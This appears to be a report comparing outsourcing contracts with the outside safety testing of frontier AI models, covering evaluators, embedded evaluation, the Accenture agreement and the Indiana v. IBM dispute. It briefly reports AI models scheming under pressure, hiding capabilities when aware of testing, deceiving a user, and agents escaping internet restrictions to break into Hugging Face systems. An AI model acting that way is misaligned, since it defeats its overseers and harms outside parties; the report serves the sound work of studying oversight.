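# Outsourcing contracts as a model for the outside testing of frontier AI safety

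## What outsourcing firms and outside safety evaluators do

Business process outsourcing (BPO) means paying another firm to run a whole recurring operation, such as payroll or claims handling, under agreed terms. The company buying the service is the client, and the firm performing it is the provider. Companies have outsourced work this way for decades. Since 2023, developers of the most capable AI models have also given outsiders the unusual task of finding out whether the developers' own products are dangerous. In September 2026, one of these developers, Anthropic, picked Accenture, a large outsourcing and consulting firm, to do some of this work.

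### Handing over a process

Companies can outsource accounts payable, the job of paying their suppliers. Mynd Solution, a vendor, lists the steps in its glossary entry *accounts payable outsourcing*. When an invoice arrives, the provider's staff extract the figures, validate them, send the invoice to the right person for approval, make the payment and reconcile the client's books with the supplier's. They repeat these steps every month. The client still decides what to buy and from whom. If the provider pays the wrong amount, anyone can find the mistake by comparing the payment with the invoice.

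Companies mostly hand over work that they need but don't compete on. Payroll and accounting are the usual candidates, according to TechTarget's *business process outsourcing (BPO)*, because they run much the same way from one company to the next. A 2005 working paper by Deepa Mani, Anitesh Barua and Andrew Whinston, which MIT Sloan Management Review's *Successful Business Process Outsourcing* summarises, was more careful about this. The three surveyed 145 executives whose organisations had outsourced something, and picked out three properties of a process that ought to shape the contract:

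- complexity, meaning how far staff have to vary their methods and how often they lack a ready solution;
- independence, meaning how far the client can change the process without disturbing others;
- strategic importance, meaning how much competitive advantage the process gives.

In their view, a company can outsource any process as long as the contract suits that process. Accounts payable is easy to outsource because its methods are settled, it is fairly separate from a company's other work, and customers don't choose a carmaker based on how it pays its bills.

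Hiring a consultant is different from outsourcing. A consultant might spend three months advising the client on how to pay invoices faster and then leave, and the client's own staff would go on paying them. When a client buys software, its staff also still run the process, only with a better tool. The distinction matters to banks, which have extra duties for whatever they outsource. One vendor, in a question to the European Banking Authority (EBA), assumed that standard licensed software does not count as outsourcing.

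### What a safety evaluation tests

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous, or whether its safeguards work. Labs run many of these tests themselves. In this report, an evaluator is an organisation outside the lab that runs safety evaluations.

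Red-teaming is the part of the work in which testers deliberately attack a model or its safeguards to find failures before others do. Usage of the term varies slightly. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI reserves it for stress tests of particular safeguards, and calls sessions in which specialists try a model on problems from their own field "expert probing".

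A capability test measures what a model can do. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asks about practical laboratory work with viruses. A high score is some evidence that the model could help someone who shouldn't have that help. OpenAI has also tried a less structured method. It gave a panel of experts a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful, and had them work through biological scenarios they devised themselves. The experts then scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice.

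Evaluators also test what a model is inclined to do, given the chance. In July 2026 Apollo Research, an evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for sabotage, strategic deception and scheming (covertly working against its developer to pursue goals the developer never intended). Apollo compared the model with its recent predecessors and with pre-release checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from before it is finished. Tests of a model's inclinations are hard to interpret. A December 2024 study listed in Apollo Research's *Scheming research* found that several of six frontier models would scheme when strongly nudged to pursue a goal, but how strong a nudge still counts as a fair test is a judgement call. Accounts payable work involves no similar judgement.

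Safeguard tests target the defences around the model. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, another evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision.) *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exercise found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

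The same model can look harmless or alarming depending on which of these a test measures. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may be incapable of helping, or it may be capable but blocked by a good filter. OpenAI therefore gave its cybersecurity and biology testers versions both with and without the safeguards. A model may also detect that it is being tested ("evaluation awareness") and then behave well or hide what it can do. OpenAI has let several evaluators read models' written reasoning, the "chain of thought", because such hiding may show only there.

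### Who the evaluators are

The field is small. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, concedes that few organisations can do this testing rigorously and securely. They come in several kinds:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures how much models can do on their own and reviews labs' assessments of risk. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months.
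- Apollo Research started in 2023 and works on AI systems that deceive the people in charge of them. Apollo Research (2024) built an early demonstration of this for the UK's AI Safety Summit, in which a language model under pressure deceived its own user.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies model behaviour such as manipulation and builds open tools for examining what agents did.
- Specialists cover one field each. SecureBio does biology; Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, does cyberattacks; Goodfire does interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.
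- Consultancies are the newcomers. Accenture will work through Faculty, its specialist AI business, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) gives the firm's knowledge of how enterprises use AI as what it brings.
- Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release and answer to a government.

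### How outside testing grew

OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. METR was then a project of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and split off at the end of that year. The list of testers has since grown. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It also said it gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and final candidates of its o3 model.

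Most of this testing went through an API, the interface by which outside software sends requests to a model. The evaluator sent prompts from its own office and studied the responses, often with access to only the final checkpoint shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes three objections to this arrangement. First, a misaligned model may do its damage inside the lab, long before release. Second, much of the risk lies in the procedures and controls around a model, which an API doesn't show. Third, models can tell that they are being tested.

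Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But events in 2026 supported the first objection, because no test of a finished product could have caught them. During internal testing, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Outside evaluators had already been gradually gaining deeper access to AI companies. METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report drew on unpublished internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR assessed each company instead of a particular release. The three weeks at Anthropic followed in March. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research,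 another outside research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done, although they could not query the model involved.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, meaning outside staff who work inside the lab with access to some internal systems and people. He cited the precedent of bank supervisors who sit among a bank's employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman followed with a similar pledge on 12 September. Anthropic announced the Accenture agreement on 18 September. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced employee-like access for a METR team.

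A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as partners. The pilots differ considerably in size. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the pilots fall short of what Altman had promised. That seems right, at least for Transluce, which says its access is not employee-like.

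Very little of this is compulsory. An Illinois law of July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have an annual outside audit from 2028. California's law of September 2026 creates an official designation for verification organisations but does not require developers to use one (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026).

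### A service or a check

An accounts payable provider does work for the client to use, whereas an outside evaluator judges the client, and people outside the lab also rely on that judgement. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. It therefore shows the material to evaluators, who report their evidence and conclusions. The public then relies on the evaluators' reports instead of reading the material itself.

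A client whose outsourcing provider botches the invoices soon finds out from angry suppliers, but a lab that receives a careless, favourable safety report may have no reason to complain. So the question is which terms of an outsourcing contract still work when the provider is assessing the buyer and outsiders rely on the assessment.

European banking rules already treat one such verdict, the statutory audit, separately from outsourcing. Under the EBA's outsourcing guidelines, a function given to an outside provider counts as outsourced if firms like the client would, or realistically could, perform it themselves. Kemp Little's *EBA Guidelines on outsourcing arrangements for payment services and e-money firms*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the guidelines exclude statutory audit because the law requires an outsider to do it. The EBA's *Guidelines on third party risk management* will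 replace the outsourcing guidelines once in force. Safety evaluation partly resembles both kinds of function, because labs can and do test their own models but can't supply an outsider's view of the result.

The Frontier Model Forum draws the same distinction when describing the role of outside assessors. They may supplement the lab with expertise or with extra staff in a busy period, which is ordinary outsourcing. They may also test the lab's safety claims using methods they choose themselves, or confirm the lab's work by checking whether its tests were sound and its conclusions justified. OpenAI used outside assessors for confirmation with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. It had deliberately trained the model to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst case. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that training, so OpenAI asked the assessors to review its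 methods. It adopted some of their recommendations and gave reasons for declining others.

One answer, then, is that a lab is buying a service from skilled people, under a contract that holds them to a standard. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published already use the language of a service contract, referring to the evaluator as "Supplier" and to its findings as "Supplier Work Product".

The other answer is that a lab is submitting to an independent check and should not set the terms. Kalkar and colleagues object that frontier companies largely decide what is assessed, who assesses it, who pays and what is published. They want licensed verification bodies whose funding does not depend on the companies they test. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants.

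The two answers differ on four points. One is whether anyone can specify the work well enough for a contract, given that the Frontier Model Forum reports a lack of technical standards for capability tests. Another is who controls access and publication. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

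The third issue is funding. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation while arguing that the money should come from a pool or from government. The last issue is dependence. The usual worry in outsourcing is that the client can no longer do without its provider, but an evaluator depends on the lab for access to the models. Accenture has a further tie to Anthropic because, according to Stanciuc, it is the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

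## How outsourcing contracts work and how they fail

Suppose a manufacturer pays a provider $1,000,000 a month to run its accounts payable. Its finance director can no longer walk down the corridor and ask why a supplier hasn't been paid. Much of an outsourcing contract exists to replace the direct control the manufacturer gave up.

### The parts of the contract

Large outsourcing deals usually have two levels of contract. The master services agreement sets the general terms between client and provider, including liability, confidentiality, audit, termination and disputes. Under it, one or more statements of work describe what the provider will do, by when and at what price. Meadows, in *Outsourcing Master Services Agreement Drafting*, calls these the legal deal and the business deal. The split lets the client add a service such as payroll later without renegotiating liability. But courts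 generally prefer the later document when two conflict, so a manager who signs a careless statement of work can undo a protection that the lawyers negotiated in the master agreement. Meadows recommends requiring the parties to list every departure from the master agreement in a separate schedule, where the lawyers will see it.

The client has duties too. For example, a provider can't pay invoices that the manufacturer's managers never approve. A responsibility matrix is a table of tasks showing who leads, who supports and what each side needs from the other. It prevents arguments about whose delay made a payment late. Meadows would also make the provider responsible for chasing the client, arguing that running the service is the provider's business.

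The contract then sets service levels, which are measured standards such as paying 98% of invoices within five days. If the provider misses a service level, a deduction called a service credit is taken from its fee.

Audit rights deal with the risk that the provider's reports are wrong. The provider has to keep records and let the client inspect its operations, controls and charges. Clients often also require a yearly report on the provider's controls from an outside auditor. According to Meadows, the parties always argue about how much notice the client must give before an audit. The client wants to investigate problems promptly, while the provider wants time to prepare and perhaps to fix problems before the client finds them.

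Prices and normal standards of service change over a long contract. A benchmarking clause lets the client hire an outside firm to compare its charges and service levels with those of similar clients. The client could try to make the provider pay for the comparison, but Meadows advises against it because of the conflict of interest. For the same reason, Stanciuc objects to Anthropic paying its own evaluator.

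The client and provider hold governance meetings to handle whatever they didn't foresee when they wrote the documents. Executives meet about the relationship as a whole and managers about each service. Clients also try to keep working with the same people, and typically get a promise that the provider's contract manager will stay for two to three years. *Unpacking Outsourcing Governance*, a Vested white paper by University of Tennessee researchers, cites work by Cullen, Seddon and Willcocks that put the cost of governing an outsourcing relationship at 3% to 8% of the contract's value, with an average of 4.2%. The manufacturer, which spends $12 million a year, should therefore expect to spend about $500,000 more a year on managing the provider.

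The termination rights deliberately favor the client. The client can usually leave because of a serious breach, a missed milestone, the provider's insolvency or a change in its ownership. It can also leave without a reason if it pays a fee. The provider can normally leave only if the client has failed to pay a substantial sum for a long time. It also may not suspend the service during a dispute, and if it does, the usual cap on its liability doesn't apply. Without these terms, a provider could win almost any dispute by threatening to stop paying the manufacturer's suppliers.

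Exit assistance obliges the provider to help move the work elsewhere when the contract ends. Meadows complains that the schedule covering it is often one of the shortest in the contract when it should be one of the longest. Neither side wants to discuss a separation while negotiating the deal. A provider that is about to lose the business has little reason to help, so clients also ask for ownership of its work product and a permanent licence to its software, so that they can run the process themselves afterwards. These terms are sensible for accounts payable, but in a contract for safety tests the standard ownership clause would make the evaluator's findings the lab's property.

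### Service levels and the price of missing them

Early outsourcing contracts in finance and accounting tended to measure as much as possible, which distracted both sides from the results that mattered. Deloitte's *Guiding principles to service level agreements* recommends sorting the measures into three tiers and attaching money directly only to the top one.

| Tier | What it covers | What happens after a miss |
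|---|---|---|
| Critical service levels | The few results the client's business depends on | The provider gives a service credit for each miss of the minimum level, and for missing the higher "expected" level three times in twelve periods |
| Key performance indicators | Important signs of how well the process is running | The provider must correct the problem; failing to do so counts as missing a critical service level |
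| Performance reports | Information about the underlying work | No target applies, but failing to deliver the report counts as missing a critical service level |

The parties then agree how much of the monthly fee is at risk. Deloitte gives 12–15% as usual. If the manufacturer puts 12% at risk, the most it can deduct in a month is $120,000. The contract divides that sum among the critical service levels by weight. Say that paying invoices on time has a weight of 25%. In March the provider pays only 96% of invoices within five days, against a required 98%. The credit is

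$1,000,000 × 0.12 × 0.25 = $30,000,

and the manufacturer pays $970,000 for the month.

Whether a service credit changes the provider's behaviour depends on the cost of hitting the target. If the provider would need extra clerks at $50,000 a month, it saves $20,000 a month by missing the target and giving the $30,000 credit. This is not dishonest, because the client agreed to the credit. But late payments may be costing the manufacturer $80,000 a month in penalties and lost discounts, and the provider's calculation leaves out that loss. Meadows notes that credits are usually well below the harm a failure causes. Clients therefore resist wording that would make the credit their only remedy, because it would cap what the provider can owe for a failure at the amount of the credit.

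Much larger credits could wipe out the provider's profit, since the amount at risk is roughly its profit margin, according to Deloitte, and a provider with no hope of profit will do only the minimum the contract requires. Deloitte prefers credits that grow with repeated misses. If a second miss within twelve months doubles the credit to $60,000, the extra clerks become the cheaper option. After repeated failures, the client can terminate the contract. Some contracts also let a provider earn credits back through several months of good performance, which weakens the penalty if it is too easy to do.

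### Unclear scope, misleading measures and lock-in

**Unclear scope.** The economist Oliver Williamson, who won a Nobel Prize in 2009, held that all complex contracts are incomplete. A provider sets its price for a list of tasks, but the manufacturer's old staff also did things that nobody had written down, such as phoning a small supplier whose invoice had the wrong order number. The provider's clerk rejects the invoice instead. When the manufacturer complains, it learns that the contract never covered such calls and that it will have to buy them as a contract change. By then the rival bidders have gone, so the provider has little competition on price.

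A longer contract doesn't necessarily help. In *Smart Contracting in IT Outsourcing*, Himmelreich, Burggraaff and De Bruyne describe a financial-services company with an 8,000-page contract. Few of the people working under it understood it thoroughly, and arguments about its meaning were so frequent that the company eventually took much of the work back in-house. Circumstances also change after signing. Another company in the article promised its provider a certain volume of work, then sold a large part of its business and could no longer supply that volume. The article recommends testing a draft contract against such scenarios before signing. An Australian government agency that did so negotiated more flexible pricing as a result.

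**Misleading measures.** A provider can meet a service level without achieving the client's real aim. Deloitte's example is a target of issuing 95% of customer invoices within ten days. Issuing an invoice after the deadline doesn't improve the provider's score, so a provider short of staff will work on newer ones. At 10,000 invoices a month, the provider can miss the deadline on 500 without penalty. If it never issues them, 3,000 invoices will be unsent after six months, even though the provider met its target every month.

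Deloitte would replace the single target with several: 90% of invoices sent within ten days, 95% within twenty and 100% within thirty. It would also count the unbilled invoices directly, which gives early warning of a cash shortage. These changes work because anyone can tell whether a bill has gone out. Where quality is harder to observe, adding targets may only lead the contractor to put more effort into whatever the client can count.

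**Lock-in.** A client is locked in when it can't leave a provider without heavy cost, because skills, data or systems have moved to the provider. Williamson attributed the problem to asset specificity, which means that an asset is worth much less outside a particular relationship. The provider's clerks may spend a year learning the manufacturer's approval rules, plant codes and difficult suppliers, knowledge that is worth little to any other client. Five firms may have competed for the original contract, but two years later only the incumbent knows how to do the work. The manufacturer's own payables staff have left or now work for the provider.

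The cost of switching providers gives the incumbent an advantage in the next negotiation. Suppose that switching would cost the manufacturer $2 million in retraining, duplicate running and late payments, and that it will need the service for another 20 months. The incumbent can then charge up to $100,000 a month more than a rival before leaving becomes worthwhile. But the client can have leverage too. If the provider has built a service centre for that client and can't easily use it elsewhere, the client can push the price down.

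The contract can reduce lock-in by giving the client software licences, ownership of data and the right to take over the provider's subcontracts. But these rights don't give the client the judgement of people who have run the process for years. A client that keeps a few experienced payables staff can at least tell whether a quote is reasonable. Meadows advises clients to settle who bears which risks while the provider is still trying to win the deal and the client can still credibly choose someone else.

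### How often outsourcing fails

Most of the published failure rates come from firms that sell help with outsourcing, so they deserve some suspicion. MIT Sloan Management Review repeated a forecast from SAP INFO Solutions that four out of five business process outsourcing contracts would need renegotiation within two years and that 20% would collapse. The renegotiation rate is less alarming than it sounds if complex contracts are always incomplete, because sensible parties will then renegotiate when the business changes. A 20% collapse rate is respectable for deals that often run for five years or more, although the contracts that survive aren't necessarily good ones.

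Himmelreich and colleagues, writing for the consultancy BCG, say that poor contracting makes many companies lose 30% or more of the value they hoped to get from outsourcing. They base this on IT outsourcing cases that BCG advised on, which may overrepresent troubled contracts because companies whose outsourcing is going smoothly have less reason to call a consultant.

Vested collects more figures of this sort. One source estimates that clients lose up to 90% of the value they expected from a deal through poor governance, and another that companies lose up to 9.2% of revenue through poor contract management. These percentages measure different things, so they can't be combined into a failure rate. The white paper also cites a Queensland audit that found a loss of about 12% of contract value, but the sums it gives, A$127 million out of A$1.5 billion, come to about 8.5%. Its authors have an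 interest here too, since they promote their own model of outsourcing contract.

The survey of 145 executives by Mani, Barua and Whinston is better evidence, because it compared arrangements instead of collecting failures. The executives answered 50 questions about the process they had outsourced, the contract they had made, and their satisfaction with the efficiency gains and the provider's reliability, responsiveness and accountability. Arrangements were more likely to deliver the expected benefits when the contract suited the complexity, independence and strategic importance of the process. This is some support for treating complicated work differently from routine work. It doesn't show that a better-suited contract causes a better result, because the same executives described the contracts and rated the results, and satisfied clients may well remember their contracts more favorably.

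There is also evidence that providers succeed when a target is clear. Deloitte, which is otherwise fairly critical of providers, says that one facing a financial penalty for falling below 95% will rarely miss that target, but complains that it has little reason to do any better. This suggests that clients can usually buy the performance they measure, and that much of the disappointment comes from what they didn't or couldn't measure.

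### Indiana v. IBM

Courts rarely decide whether an outsourcing provider's failures were serious enough to justify ending the contract, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. Indiana's dispute with IBM is an exception, and the judgments show how a contract with nearly every protection described above can still fail badly.

In December 2006 the State signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion master services agreement with IBM to modernise how it handled applications for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance) and other benefits. Governor Mitch Daniels had called the existing arrangements "America's worst welfare system". People would apply online or through a call centre instead of meeting a caseworker in a county office, and staff would process the applications centrally. About 1,500 state employees were to move to IBM's subcontractors, but the State kept the final decision on eligibility.

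Indiana's agreement with IBM ran to more than 160 pages, plus 44 exhibits, schedules and appendices. *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (David, 2016), the Indiana Supreme Court's judgment, describes its terms on performance. The agreement opened with a list of "Policy Objectives", including efficient, accurate and timely decisions on eligibility, but under another clause these objectives could not expand IBM's obligations. Eight standards defined satisfactory performance, including whether the State judged the service satisfactory and IBM's efforts to help the State achieve the Policy Objectives.

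Under a schedule to the contract, missing a critical milestone in the changeover would cost IBM $150,000 to $350,000, according to the Court of Appeals judgment in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (Vaidik, 2014). Missing a key performance indicator would cost only $500 to $5,000. The State was paying IBM and its subcontractors roughly $12 million a month, so the largest deduction for a missed indicator was about 0.04% of a month's payments. The service levels for accuracy would not apply until all 92 counties had the new system, which never happened.

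IBM started with twelve counties in October 2007. From the start, callers couldn't get through and staff processed applications late. Then the recession more than doubled the State's unemployment rate, floods hit most of the state, and a new state health insurance plan drew more applicants than officials had predicted. The State nevertheless extended the system to 59 counties and expanded IBM's work on eleven occasions, adding $178 million to the price. In October 2008 a senior official gave IBM mostly nines and tens out of ten in a satisfaction survey.

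Five months later Anne Murphy, the welfare agency's new head, sent IBM a list of 36 problems, including long waits, missing letters and high staff turnover. IBM replied that 21 of them matched no measure in the contract and six more concerned standards not yet in force, leaving nine, by its count, that fell under a standard in force at the time. In early July 2009 the two sides nevertheless agreed on a plan to correct the problems. Later that month the federal Medicaid agency found that Indiana was consistently failing to meet federal requirements for processing applications.

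In September 2009 the State decided to bring back local offices and face-to-face meetings. It asked IBM to run this "hybrid" system but couldn't afford the price. In October, less than three years into the contract, the State terminated it for cause. It had paid IBM about $437 million by then. The State and IBM sued each other on the same day in May 2010.

The trial judge, David Dreyer, found after six weeks of evidence that IBM had not committed a material breach, meaning one serious enough to justify termination for cause. He accepted that IBM had consistently missed its timeliness targets. The State estimated that at least 80,000 of about a million applications had been late over twelve months. But IBM had consistently met 19 of 24 performance indicators, and the contract set the same damages for missing the timeliness targets as for missing the others. IBM had also paid the agreed damages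 each time, which in Dreyer's view was an alternative way of performing the contract. A provider that paid damages because they cost less than doing the work could therefore use those payments as a legal defence. Dreyer nonetheless wrote that "neither party deserves to win this case," in a ruling quoted in The Indiana Lawyer's *State must pay $52M over terminated welfare contract*.

In 2014 the Court of Appeals reversed the trial judge's ruling on the breach. It found the contract's main purpose in the Policy Objectives, under which IBM had agreed to get food and medical care to poor people on time. The court held that IBM had failed to do this and that good scores on document scanning couldn't make up for the failure.

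The Supreme Court reached the same result in 2016 on narrower grounds. The contract let the State terminate for a breach, or a series of breaches, that was "material considering this Agreement as a whole". David held that this test replaced the general factors that courts use when a contract has no test of its own. He agreed with IBM that the Policy Objectives could not create duties by themselves, because the contract ruled that out. But the parties had made IBM's efforts towards the objectives one of the eight standards, and had agreed to interpret unclear terms in line with the objectives. The objectives were therefore one factor in judging IBM's performance.

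David also rejected the argument that paying damages protected IBM from termination, because the damages clause expressly preserved the State's right to terminate. The State's dissatisfaction also counted if it was reasonable, and IBM's own executives had admitted that it was. The recession and the floods didn't excuse IBM, because the contract had procedures for both and IBM had used neither. The extra health plan applications didn't excuse it either, because IBM had received extra fees for them. The benefits the State had gained, including less fraud and lower administrative costs, didn't make up for the failures. The breaches together justified termination, though no single one was enough.

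The State won partly because its lawyers had written the contract's purpose into the performance standards. If the contract had contained only the indicators and the clause limiting the Policy Objectives, IBM would have had a much stronger case. The satisfaction standard also helped the State, but such a standard works only when the client wants the job done well.

Ending the contract was expensive for the State even though it was in the right. It had to pay IBM $40 million for taking over seven of its subcontracts and about $9.5 million for equipment it kept. Nearly ten years after the termination, *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (David, 2019) upheld damages of $128 million for the State, or about $78.2 million after subtracting what the State owed IBM. Justice Slaughter dissented in part, because most of the damages covered the cost of the hybrid system,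 which IBM had never agreed to build. He expected future providers either to avoid working for Indiana or to charge more because a court might hold them to more than they had promised.

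## The case for buying safety tests as a service

Indiana outsourced an entire welfare system to IBM. A lab that hires outside testers usually buys much less, such as three weeks of attacks on one model, and keeps the decisions about that model for itself. The labs and their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describe much outside testing this way. They argue that labs need skills and staff they don't have, and that a contract can supply both without exposing anything dangerous. Contracting is also quick, since a lab can hire a tester next month, while a licensed inspectorate would probably need a new law.

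### Expertise, capacity and secrecy

Frontier labs employ many people who can train a model but far fewer who have grown a virus. To judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work, a tester has to know where such experiments usually go wrong. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), when labs bring in outside help to extend their own testing, it is most often for specialist knowledge. Biosecurity specialists can spot a dangerous use of a harmless-looking answer, and professional hackers can tell whether a model's skills would work against a real target. Some of the relevant knowledge is classified, so a lab may not be able to get it by hiring.

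OpenAI went to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for help in July 2025, and a team with expertise in both cybersecurity and AI agents looked for new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's agent products. This is evidence that labs lack some skills, but because the center is a public body, it isn't evidence that paying a vendor is the best way to get them.

A lab in San Francisco may offer its model in dozens of languages, but few of its safety staff could judge whether a reply in Hausa about a local election would inflame a dispute. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI recruits outside red-teamers with expertise in regional politics, as well as in cybersecurity and the natural sciences.

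Labs may also need many testers at once and then hardly any. More than 70 outside experts helped OpenAI assess the risks of GPT-4o, a model it released in 2024. Suppose a lab releases four models a year and needs 40 specialists for three weeks each time. Permanent employees would have this work for only 12 weeks of the year, and a good virologist probably wouldn't take a job like that. An outside firm can share the same specialists among several labs and let them keep up their own research in between. This argument gets weaker as labs move from testing before release to testing throughout training, because continuous testing gives permanent staff enough to do.

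The need for secrecy is probably the best argument for a contract. Some tests require material that a lab shouldn't release to anyone who asks, such as a helpful-only model, which answers harmful requests. Publishing such a model for testing would also let anyone misuse it. A contract limits access to chosen people, obliges them to protect what they see, and gives the lab a legal remedy if they don't. The Forum recommends that labs share only the minimum information a test requires, and that assessors show they can keep it safe before they receive it. However, a confidentiality clause can hide findings that embarrass a lab as effectively as it hides instructions for making a weapon.

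### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

The Frontier Model Forum divides outside assessment into three functions, and a service contract suits some of them much better than others.

**Confirmation** means checking tests the lab has already run. The assessor may rerun a test with the same prompts and scoring, which is most useful when the result was surprising or fell just short of a danger threshold. Repeating a test can expose mistakes in how the lab ran it, or show that a small change of wording alters the score.

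The assessor may instead review the method. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, a model has to break into a practice system and find hidden text. A reviewer would ask whether success requires real attacking skill or only a talent for puzzles. The broadest kind of confirmation is a review of the lab's whole argument, from the test results to the decision to release. Common faults in these arguments include treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. But a reviewer who only reads documents learns how the lab meant its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they actually work.

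**Robustness** means testing the lab's safety claims with different methods that the assessor chooses. Apollo Research's tests for scheming are an example. The Forum also counts attacks on a model's safeguards as robustness testing. When several groups reach the same result with different methods, the result is less likely to be a quirk of one test.

**Supplementation** means helping the lab do its own testing. An outside biologist might design a test that the lab's staff couldn't, or a firm might supply extra testers before a release.

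Supplementation is the closest to ordinary outsourcing. The lab decides what it needs and uses the result itself, so it has a reason to complain if the work is bad. The Forum also says supplementation depends on clear communication and well-defined scopes of work, which a statement of work is meant to provide.

Even so, hiring outsiders to supplement a lab's expertise can turn into a check on the lab. Under the safety frameworks that labs have adopted, a model that crosses a capability threshold needs further safeguards before the lab proceeds. A lab may sincerely want a virologist's help building a test and then dislike the result because it delays a launch.

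### How OpenAI buys its tests

OpenAI sorts its outside assessments into independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and probing by subject experts. These correspond roughly to robustness, confirmation and supplementation.

For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged independent evaluations of several risks:

- working alone on long tasks
- scheming, deception and evading oversight
- planning feasible laboratory work
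- carrying out cyberattacks.

OpenAI gave the testers some of its own results so that they knew which improvements to look for. Where necessary, it also agreed to "zero data retention", meaning it doesn't store the testers' exchanges with the model. For the gpt-oss review, OpenAI spent several weeks sharing records of its test runs and collecting recommendations.

Red-teaming campaigns are closer to a standard purchase. OpenAI defines the scope, selects the red-teamers, decides which models they may use and sets the format of their final reports. It can then turn their findings into tests that it reuses on later models.

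OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either in money or by covering the cost of using its models, though some decline on principle. It says that payment never depends on the result. That policy rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but an evaluator may still hope that a favorable report will lead to more work. OpenAI says it pays because testing organisations need stable funding to survive, and a field this small seems unlikely to grow if it relies on volunteers.

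Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, checking for confidential information and factual errors. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI has released, evaluators may use their findings in non-commercial research if they reveal nothing confidential and first get OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information includes outputs from any model version that isn't publicly available on the proposed publication date.

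If an evaluator finds a dangerous behaviour in a March checkpoint and OpenAI trains the behaviour away before releasing the model in May, the evaluator still needs permission to publish the finding, because the March version remains unreleased. OpenAI sometimes gives permission. METR, Apollo Research and the cybersecurity specialist Irregular have all published reports on its models after a review.

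These terms are normal for a service. A manufacturer, for example, would not let the company that handles its accounts payable publish a list of its suppliers and what it pays them. But the terms are much harder to defend when OpenAI cites the work done under them to persuade the public that a model is safe.

### The Accenture agreement

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced the largest arrangement of this kind described here. Accenture's Faculty business would lead the work, evaluating and red-teaming Anthropic's models, testing their safeguards and assessing their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developer intends.

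Accenture had only recently acquired this expertise. In January, Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) reported that Accenture had agreed to buy Faculty, a British company with about 400 staff. Faculty had already worked on model safety with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AI Spectrum India, and had helped the UK AI Security Institute assess general-purpose models. It also sold software for analysing business data, so not all of its staff were safety evaluators.

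Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. That averages at least $200 million a year from each company, compared with METR's $71 million of new commitments in six months. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* (2026) described the money as committed, but "expect to invest" is a weaker promise. Building capacity could also include hiring, training and computing equipment, so the figure may cover more than the price of the tests.

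The evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic says this will let them watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk to staff. It expects them to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and give the public a better account of the risks. The agreement combines red-teaming, which a provider could do under an ordinary statement of work, with verifying Anthropic's commitments on the public's behalf, which is closer to an audit.

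Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report their findings, and that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation. For now Anthropic pays Accenture, which is also a large customer of its products. The companies were still working out many of the practical details.

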